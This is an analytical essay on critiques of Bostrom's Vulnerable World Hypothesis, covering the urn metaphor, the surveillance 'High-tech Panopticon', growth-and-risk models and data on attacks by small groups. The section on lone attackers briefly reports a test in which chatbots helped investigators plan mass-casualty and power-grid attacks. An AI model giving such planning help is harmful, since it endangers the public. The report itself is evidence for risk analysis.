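# Critiques of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis: Surveillance, Liberty and the Urn Model

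## What Bostrom argued and what he left open

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly strengthens its control over individuals and states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Most of the criticism since has been directed at his conclusion that general protection against dangerous inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone and global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements.

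### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful, or mixed blessings). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. No one can return a ball to the urn, because people cannot un-invent things. He later amends the picture so that inventors get some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it.

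His main illustration is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could hardly persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would discover the method anyway. The police could confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years.

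In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under a regime of informant networks, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The story shows that Szilard had no way of knowing in advance which kind of world he lived in, and that a fact of physics nobody had chosen spared everyone. It is not evidence that any real technology is as dangerous as the one it imagines.

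### The definition

The formal statement is more careful than the picture. If technological development continues, Bostrom writes, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition", his name for a world order with three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
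- Global governance is limited. No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act on perceived self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold far below extinction because he wants to know when the default outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people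 who are deeply suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent harm on this scale.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since the "unless" clause leaves a way out. Because of that clause, if the VWH is true and technology keeps advancing, it follows almost by definition that safety requires a change in policing, governance or human motives. Someone who thinks vaccines or other defences would be enough to contain a dangerous invention is therefore denying that the invention is a black ball.

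Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. An example is a germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. The Cold War might have gone this way if missile submarines had been easy to track, because whichever superpower struck first could then have expected to escape retaliation.
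- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. Ordinary greenhouse gas emissions would qualify if they were heating the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, so that even well-coordinated people would decide to go ahead and would cause a catastrophe by accident. The example is a physics experiment that starts converting the Earth into strange matter, an outcome that physicists consider vanishingly unlikely.

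### The argument, step by step

With these definitions in place, the argument comes down to five steps.

1. The urn of possible inventions may contain a black ball.
2. If research continues, someone will eventually draw it.
3. Giving up technology, changing people's motives and taking specific countermeasures would give only partial protection.
4. General protection therefore needs both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
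5. So there is a pro tanto reason to build both, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other considerations can outweigh.

Much of the argument depends on step 3, because Bostrom arrives at policing and governance by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and so harmful that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, a term he applies to the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as well as to extinction. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would have researchers avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks. But this mostly delays the danger, and it fails where destruction remains easier than defence.

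Bostrom thinks changing people's motives would work no better. Even a large cut in the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might leave enough of them to carry out a Type 1 threat. For Type 2b, he imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that this tipping point doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, disaster would be averted only if the saving fell between those two figures.

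Each specific countermeasure also has a weakness. Censorship does not stop independent rediscovery. Controls on materials are useless when the materials are widely available, and deterrence does not work on people who accept being caught.

That leaves policing to deal with dangerous individuals and global governance to deal with dangerous states. Some cases need both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom claims only that the combination would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". Better coordination alone would not prevent a Type 0 accident, which by definition is one that people would cause even if they were well coordinated. He also concedes that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse.

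Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Those who reject the urn model dispute steps 1 and 2. They doubt that an invention has a fixed colour before society decides what to do with it, or that someone must eventually draw every ball. Those who think dangerous individuals are too few or too incapable, or that targeted measures would contain them, dispute the claim in steps 3 and 4 that only universal monitoring gives general protection. Those who fear totalitarianism mainly dispute step 5, because a surveillance state might do more harm than the danger it guards against, or might itself cause a catastrophe.

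### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what extremely effective policing could look like with a society he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. When the software flags something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them. Other software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

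Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He says in a note that the tag's name is meant as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be applied. In other notes he suggests variants, such as showing flagged footage to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least 10 of them think it deserves a closer look, or tagging only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

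Bostrom also writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is US$1.12 trillion a year, which stays below 1 per cent as long as world GDP is above US$112 trillion. He gives no breakdown of the US$140 and presents it as a level that costs might fall to, so it works better as an illustration than as an estimate. He adds that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

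Bostrom argues that it could be too late to start building such a system once a black ball comes into view. Construction would take years, while the warning might be a matter of days or hours. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might work out how anyone could use it to kill. International agreement takes even longer. The superpowers spent decades under an acknowledged threat of nuclear annihilation and achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving it largely unused, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries its own danger.

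### Does Bostrom advocate mass surveillance?

Many readers have taken all this as a proposal. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of how scholars study threats to humanity's survival, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp describe extreme preventive policing and widespread surveillance as "Bostrom's preferred solution". Cremer was working at Bostrom's institute at the time. The 2024 book version keeps that phrase and says that the hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* likewise says that Bostrom argues for "enlarged state capacity". Other critics describe his position more carefully. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which also disputes his premises, reports him as saying that people should consider such surveillance to the extent that the hypothesis is true.

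Bostrom's defenders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, call the stronger reading unfair, and passages in his paper support them. He concludes that his reflections provide "a pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but adds in the next sentence that "we have not settled whether these things would be desirable all-things-considered". He also describes the possible harms: despots could become safe from rebellion, majorities could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and a pernicious ideology could permanently capture a world government. He advises beginning with modest steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of biological materials and equipment.

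Critics answer that powerful readers will disregard Bostrom's qualifications. He published in a policy journal, and the article opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where he writes that for a general capacity to handle black balls that let individuals kill on a mass scale, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He ends by advising anyone able to influence policing or global governance that "fundamental changes in those domains may be the only way" to gain a "general ability" to protect civilization from dangerous new technologies. Cremer and Kemp quote a much stronger version of this advice from a 2021 magazine article for the general public. It omits the words "general ability", so that the changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Critics also cite Bostrom's appearances at TED and with the podcaster Sam Harris, where,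 they say, the surveillance system became the centrepiece. The TED conversation supports them only in part, because Bostrom described the tag and universal monitoring but also broke in to stress the huge downsides and massive risks.

The defenders are right about what Bostrom recommends. "Preferred solution" is a poor description of something whose costs he says he has not weighed. But "pro tanto" does not make the argument neutral. He says the reason is roughly as strong as the VWH is probable, and he thinks nobody should be confident that the VWH is false. This implies that the reason has real weight today, and he says the case for such policies should become "more favourable than it otherwise would have been". He is therefore arguing for a move towards such policies, though not for a particular end point.

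Cremer and Kemp also worry that would-be autocrats could use the argument as cover, whatever Bostrom intended. They support this with precedents such as the Patriot Act, which the United States passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they don't cite any government that has invoked his paper.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on the working version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) makes a complaint that holds on either reading. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of policing and global governance, partly because he considers them "already rather well known and widely appreciated". Hanson replies that existing scholarship on governance already covers both its advantages and its problems, so anyone who extends that work into the far future to look for new benefits should look just as hard for new downsides. He also warns that "bad cases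 make bad law". Unlikely, extreme scenarios can support less governance as well as more, and weighing the two sets may be very hard.

Bostrom kept the sentence in the published article and added that his silence does not mean the opposing arguments are weak. That is fair, but it covers only the costs people already know about. He raises a few less familiar ones, mostly in the endnotes. One is that leaders with surveillance powers might become more prone to foolish decisions that make an accidental catastrophe more likely. Another is that an AI police force and robot workers could remove some of the restraints that now keep a ruler from killing much of the population, although he thinks the same technologies would often weaken the ruler's motive to do so.

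## The urn as a picture of invention

The first two steps of Bostrom's argument are that the urn may hold a black ball and that continued research will eventually draw it. Both sound almost self-evident once a reader has the urn in mind, and critics suspect that the picture does too much of the persuading. In its simplest form it carries four assumptions:

- A ball's colour never changes. An invention is dangerous or safe whatever else people have invented.
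- Draws are independent. Pulling out one ball has no effect on which ball comes next.
- Nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it.
- The drawing goes on until the urn is empty, so every ball comes out.

Bostrom does not hold strictly to any of the four, and his first endnote concedes that the metaphor has "important limitations". He says vulnerabilities can open and close. Easy nukes would stop being a threat once people could cheaply prevent the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, so the colour of that ball depends on which others have already been drawn. He gives the balls textures that correlate with colour, so a researcher can get some clue before drawing one. He ties some balls together with elastic bands, so that pulling one drags others along, and he makes the urn "highly tubular" because certain technologies have to come before others. He also imagines a crowd of prospectors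 reaching in at once, rather than a single careful hand.

He needs these repairs himself. Differential technological development, the policy he favours, makes no sense if every colour comes as a complete surprise.

### Must someone draw every ball?

The fourth assumption comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and that people will eventually invent whatever they can. The urn metaphor builds in this assumption, because anyone who keeps drawing from a finite urn without putting balls back will empty it. Bostrom's statement that "we will eventually reach it and pull it out" is therefore true of an urn, whether or not it is true of research.

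Bostrom does not commit to determinism. He argues that differential development would be worthwhile even if determinism were correct, because the order and timing of inventions would still matter. A defence that arrives before the weapon prevents the danger, and one that arrives soon afterwards shortens the time in which safety depends on luck. Delaying a dangerous invention may also give society time to become better able to cope with it. He adds that if devastation were unavoidable, many people would still prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones were dead.

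His crowd of prospectors gives a better reason than determinism for expecting dangerous draws. In another endnote he points out that when many actors can each take a step independently, the probability that somebody takes it approaches one as their number grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 laboratories could each pursue a dangerous line of research and that each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. This argument requires many laboratories with the same opportunity, but no law of history, and it weakens if a treaty or a shared taboo makes their decisions less independent.

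There is also good reason to doubt that the urn will ever be empty. In a footnote to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that most possible technologies will probably never be discovered, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. For example, a protein chain of 100 links, each chosen from the 20 standard amino acids, has about 10^130 possible forms. No civilization could make and test more than a tiny fraction of them, so a black ball in such an urn might never be drawn.

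How reassuring this is depends on how people search. Nielsen himself notes that chance has explored almost none of the possible states of matter, even over billions of years, whereas someone who understands the relevant physics can head straight for the dangerous ones. He is replying to people who argue that a catastrophic state of matter must be impossible because, if it were easy to produce, chance would already have produced it. The search space is too large to support the claim that every ball must come out, but people may still draw a black ball if it lies where the curious or hostile are likely to look.

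### When repeated drawing leads to disaster

Drawing from the urn forever does not necessarily end in disaster, as two invented urns show. In the first, every draw carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying civilization. The chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 1,000 draws and 5 per cent after 3,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. In the second, the first draw is ten times as dangerous, with a risk of 1 per cent, but the risk halves with each draw after that. The risks add up to about 2 per cent, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent.

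The first urn leads to doom because the risk per draw never falls. But a falling risk does not always prevent doom. If the tenth draw were a tenth as dangerous as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as dangerous and so on, the sum of the risks would still grow without limit and the chance of survival would still tend to zero. The decline would be very slow. If the first draw carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving a million draws would be about 87 per cent.

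The simple urn leaves out whatever would make the risk fall. Critics who are optimistic about technology think they can supply it.

### Antidotes and the case for speed

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that nobody can foresee a ball's colour but denies that draws are independent. Some inventions are antidotes that remove or reduce the danger of others. Strict state control of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system. People might protect themselves against easy nukes by building blast-resistant buildings or living much further apart. Even an invention with no bearing on a particular danger can help by making society rich enough to afford precautions.

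The essay then assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote of its own, and that a civilization that had discovered everything would be safe. On these assumptions, danger comes only from drawing balls in the wrong order. The essay concludes that progress should be fast and wide, with many people drawing at once.

The argument for width is easiest to follow with two balls, one black and one its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of getting the black ball first, while someone who draws both together is safe. The benefit is smaller in a larger urn. If one of 100 balls is black and another is its antidote, the black ball comes out before its antidote in 50 per cent of cases when someone draws one ball at a time. Drawing ten at a time reduces this to 45.5 per cent, because the two balls now share a batch one time in eleven.

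That is a real improvement, but it does not save a civilization with many black balls ahead of it. If the 100 balls include ten such pairs and a black ball kills at once, all ten antidotes arrive in time about once in 1,000 tries when people draw one ball at a time. Drawing ten at a time raises this to roughly once in 430. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much survival depends on having time to react.

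The essay's argument depends even more on the assumption that every black ball has an antidote. The essay treats this as almost certain, partly on the grounds that harmless inventions will outnumber black balls by at least 500 million to one. But the ratio matters less than the essay suggests, since most harmless inventions do nothing against a plague. Bostrom expressly allows for vulnerabilities where destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity, and he suspects that nuclear explosions may have no technical defence. If even one black ball has no antidote, wider and faster drawing only brings it out sooner.

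In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, the physicist David Deutsch makes a broader claim that does not depend on matching pairs. He thinks the probability calculation behind the urn is mistaken, because each white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones. Fundamental knowledge in particular protects people from dangers they have not yet thought of. He points out that several other human species could create knowledge, and all of them are extinct, as are nearly all past civilizations. A little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation, he says, would have saved them, while too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed anyone. He concludes that people should draw faster, and that the restrictions Bostrom considers would themselves end up destroying civilization.

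Bostrom largely agrees about the historical record. He knows of no civilization that its own inventions destroyed, though he mentions local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, who may have collapsed after cutting down their forests. But past societies were too weak to destroy the world, so their survival is weak evidence about societies that can. Deutsch has little reason to object, since he rejects inferring the future from the past and cites history mainly to answer opponents on their own terms. His stronger point is that fundamental knowledge is generally useful, but it is useful for weapons too. The physics that explained the atom also made the bomb possible. In Bostrom's amended urn, drawing a white ball may lighten the colour of some balls still inside while also pulling a black one towards the opening by an elastic band. Deutsch gives a reason to expect the first effect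 but no way to show that it will always outweigh the second.

The case for speed is stronger than the case for width, provided civilization can survive for a while after drawing a black ball. *Enlightenment Values* notes that faster progress brings distant inventions forward by more years than near ones. If a black ball is due in 10 years and its antidote in 30, doubling the pace moves them to years 5 and 15 and shortens the gap from 20 years to 10. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year of the gap, the total risk falls from about 18 per cent to 10.

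The result changes if the danger comes from each act of invention. Suppose people must make 20 inventions before they have the antidote, and each carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 18 per cent, whether the inventions take 20 years or ten.

### The economists' version

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this difference formally. They call danger that depends on the technology people already have "state risk", and danger from introducing new technology "transition risk". They study existential catastrophe, a much higher threshold than Bostrom's civilizational devastation.

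For state risk, let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the risk per year at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which the level rises. Cumulative risk X is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Speed appears only in the denominator of X, so moving twice as fast halves X. If X were 0.4, doubling the speed throughout would raise the chance of survival from 67 to 82 per cent. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed cannot make matters worse.

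Stopping technological development is the worst choice in this model, because a civilization that stays at one level of technology faces the same risk every year, and any constant risk will eventually destroy it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that going back would not help for long. A world returned to its condition in 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the following century again.

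They admit that this simple model gives no reason to think the risk will ever fall, but they find one in economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a long future matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Under good policy, the yearly risk would first rise and then fall. In one simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival, initially 65 per cent, by about 0.7 percentage points.

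Trammell and Aschenbrenner place draws from Bostrom's urn under transition risk, where their result is much less clear. Without a policy response, the total risk depends on how the yearly risk changes with the pace of technological development. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because each stretch of development takes half as long. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles. That could happen if new technologies were more dangerous in combination, or if regulators could not keep up.

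In the model, good policy can tip the balance back towards speed, partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That assumption fits monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

In a revised version under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically positive and may well be high. They reason that some growth is safer than none as long as existing technology poses any risk at all (passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

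This is a good argument against a general halt to technology, which Bostrom already rejects, but a weaker one against steering its development. The model speeds up every technology equally, and the paper accepts that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering germs may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall pace would. It also shows that speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures advance on a fixed schedule can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The paper states that its results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since wealth lowers risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

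### Can anyone see a ball's colour first?

Steering invention requires some foresight, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up on foresight too early. Surveillance and policing deal with a dangerous technology after someone has invented it. Ćirković would rather find the black balls while they are still in the urn, and presumably leave them there.

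He proposes a map of possible technologies, modelled on the "tech trees" of strategy games, in which each invention unlocks others. Researchers would mark the branches that lead to danger and those that could stabilize civilization. For technologies that nobody can build yet, he would rely on exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits. He compares the task to repairing a car with tens of thousands of parts. A driver who knows nothing about them may despair, but a good mechanic needs only a rough mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

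Ćirković raises the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He answers with a list of confident predictions that failed, such as Orville Wright's statement that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. The list shows that experts often call feasible things impossible, but he concedes that it does not show that this project is feasible. The comparison with a mechanic is also too favourable to the project, since a mechanic works on a finished machine and has seen many like it break down.

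Deutsch's more basic objection is that nobody can predict knowledge that does not exist yet, because predicting its content would mean already having it. A forecaster in 1900 could not have included nuclear power in a study of future energy, since nobody knew that radioactivity could be used in that way. *Enlightenment Values* adds that if nuclear war one day kills billions, quantum mechanics will turn out to have been a black ball, although no one would have called it that when it was developed.

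Nielsen's thought experiment illustrates how well hidden a danger can be from people who don't know the relevant science. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the grains alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which would release more oxygen and spread the fire across the planet. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood a good deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet may not be physically possible.

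A successful map would itself be dangerous, because it would list the most destructive things people could build. Publishing it would recreate Szilard's dilemma in the easy-nukes story. Nielsen suspects that for some inventions, knowing they are possible is almost enough to produce them. He recalls that the bomb designer Ted Taylor deliberately left out details when he described a crude nuclear device to the writer John McPhee, but that another physicist read the interview and worked out a design.

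Foresight can still be useful over short distances. Researchers can follow Bostrom's advice not to work on bioweapons or on laser methods of enriching uranium without knowing everything in the urn. *Enlightenment Values* does not object to researchers avoiding obviously dangerous work, but it does object to governments trying to enforce such choices. A clumsy rule blocks several technologies at once, and some of them may be antidotes to dangerous ones. The essay argues that a ban on laser enrichment would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from using it for nuclear power, while North Korea and Iran would ignore it. This is a fair warning about such bans, but it applies less to controls on who can buy equipment, because those do not depend on the buyer's good will.

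### Danger in the whole collection

Nielsen no longer thinks that the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology alone settle whether cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" exist. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems exposed to it, which are products of history. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building regulations. He would instead ask which combinations of technologies a civilization will pass through, and whether any of them makes catastrophe almost inevitable.

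He calls the optimistic answer the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing and governance. He describes it as a very rough converse of the VWH and sees a continuum of positions between the two. Strictly, both could be true, because he writes of civilization being extinguished, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. For example, a technology that was sure to kill a fifth of the population and no more would be consistent with both hypotheses.

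Nielsen says he believed in a friendly world for most of his life without examining the belief, and he suspects many technology enthusiasts still do. He has no proof that the belief is false, but he objects to people treating it as the default and asking only the other side for arguments. His objection seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who assumes a black ball exists because the urn metaphor suggests one.

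David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores unknown ground in search of rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, which corresponds to Bostrom's black ball, or dig so carelessly that the ground gives way. Similarly, white and grey inventions could pile up until society depends on so many connected systems that one failure brings down the rest.

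Manheim's simplest model is a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…, with one factor for each part. With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and draft animals and could borrow from its neighbours, with a modern farm that relies on satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, where a fault can disrupt many farms at once.

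The urn picture leaves out this possibility, but Bostrom's formal definition covers it, because the definition refers to "a set of capabilities" and does not require any single invention to be deadly. The possibility also complicates the case for antidotes, since a vaccine that needs specialized factories and refrigerated transport adds to the systems that have to keep working. Universal monitoring would do little against a collapse that nobody intends and that results from legal activity.

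Manheim presents inevitable fragility as a hypothesis that would be refuted if future technologies favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers became good enough at spotting weak points to fix them in time. Computer networks already show that people can make a complex system robust by design, although Manheim notes that such designs protect mainly against the faults their designers expected.

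## Dangerous individuals and the need for universal surveillance

Bostrom's case for universal surveillance rests on Type 1 vulnerabilities, such as "easy nukes", where a technology makes it easy for a few people to devastate civilization. A black ball of this kind harms nobody until somebody chooses to use it. Surveillance plays a smaller part in his answer to the other types. Dangerous emissions, for example, take years to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and can tolerate missing a few.

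### Has one person's power to kill grown?

Many people in the technology world believe that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson replies that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He later cited two others in support. The writer Kevin Kelly said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018 the researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

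Kelly's claim is hard to accept literally, because a lone pilot can crash an airliner with hundreds of people aboard. Sandberg's cost comparison assumes that attackers pay for their weapons, but a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that they could steal them.

Data on chemical and biological attacks mostly support Hanson. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 incidents, which killed 44 people. Incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–21. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, while genetic engineering went from its first experiments to routine use. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents up to 2014, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Blades have hardly changed in centuries, yet *Trends and characteristics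 of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* finds that 44 per cent of such attacks over 50 years came between 2014 and 2020. The number of attacks seems to depend more on conflicts and motives than on what technology allows.

None of these series covers hacking, where one person's reach has plausibly grown most, and none runs past 2021. Newer warnings concern AI. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked users whose work could support biological weapons. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, describes a test in which four chatbots helped investigators plan attacks. These reports are evidence of capability, but they don't show that attacks have increased.

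A flat trend is only weak evidence against the VWH, because the hypothesis concerns inventions that nobody has made yet, and the trend could stay flat until someone draws the black ball. Nielsen says that for this sort of reason the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, though knowledge of fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics can make it more or less plausible. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, a former teacher of physics and chemistry, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy's experience with explosives did not extend to fission. Still, a flat trend counts slightly against the VWH if a steady rise in the harm done by small groups would have supported it.

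*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests why the trend might be flat. New capabilities usually reach large organizations first and small groups later, as they become cheaper. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech each employ thousands of people, whereas the small groups that tried to design their own covid vaccines mostly needed expert members, used older techniques or got worse results. Anyone planning mass murder also has trouble recruiting experts, because most people don't want to cause death and destruction. If the pattern holds, governments will usually have some time to prepare before a dangerous capability reaches lone attackers. Easy nukes would break the pattern, and a single exception like that could be enough to devastate civilization.

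Hanson's warning that bad cases make bad law applies especially to universal surveillance, which is a remedy for the most extreme of Bostrom's scenarios. He adds that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the policy response to alarming forecasts about nanotechnology as an example. He would make improving governance a priority, rather than keep it weak, so that people can gain its benefits without its drawbacks.

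### How many people would do it?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive. He cites no survey or count of cases for the figure. He reasons that people vary so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of them will choose it, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He sees many of the same motives in malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

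How much the size of the residual matters depends on the weapon. If each attacker can destroy one city, a residual of one in ten million (800 people) might still devastate civilization, while one in a hundred million (80 people) probably would not. If a single release can kill billions, one attacker is enough to devastate civilization.

Surveys of destructive attitudes cannot show how many people would act on them. Kevin Arceneaux, Timothy Gravelle and colleagues studied what they call the "need for chaos" and found high levels of it in about 20 per cent of people, which is 200,000 times as many as one in a million. But PsyPost (2022) quotes them as saying that a considerable fraction of this group does not want destruction for its own sake and imagines rebuilding institutions without violence.

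Catherine Brewer argues in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, that few people want a global catastrophe. Some groups use destruction as a means to an end, and governments can negotiate with them. World-ending cults want it for its own sake, but they are much rarer, and Brewer expects them to be less competent and less well connected. She adds that terrible acts already seem feasible, yet they don't happen. Either such acts are harder than they look, the people who want to commit them are less capable than others fear, or existing precautions work better than people realize.

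The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo complicates this argument because it had ample resources and sought both nuclear and biological weapons. But it never achieved mass destruction with either, which supports the argument. Brewer's point is strongest while such weapons remain difficult to make, since easy nukes would require hardly any competence.

### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful a future weapon will be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

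If the number of people needed to cause a catastrophe is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range from one person upwards, the chance that a residual of N people is enough is proportional to log N. Halving N then reduces the risk by a fraction log 2 / log N. When N is 8,000, that is 0.3/3.9, or about 8 per cent.

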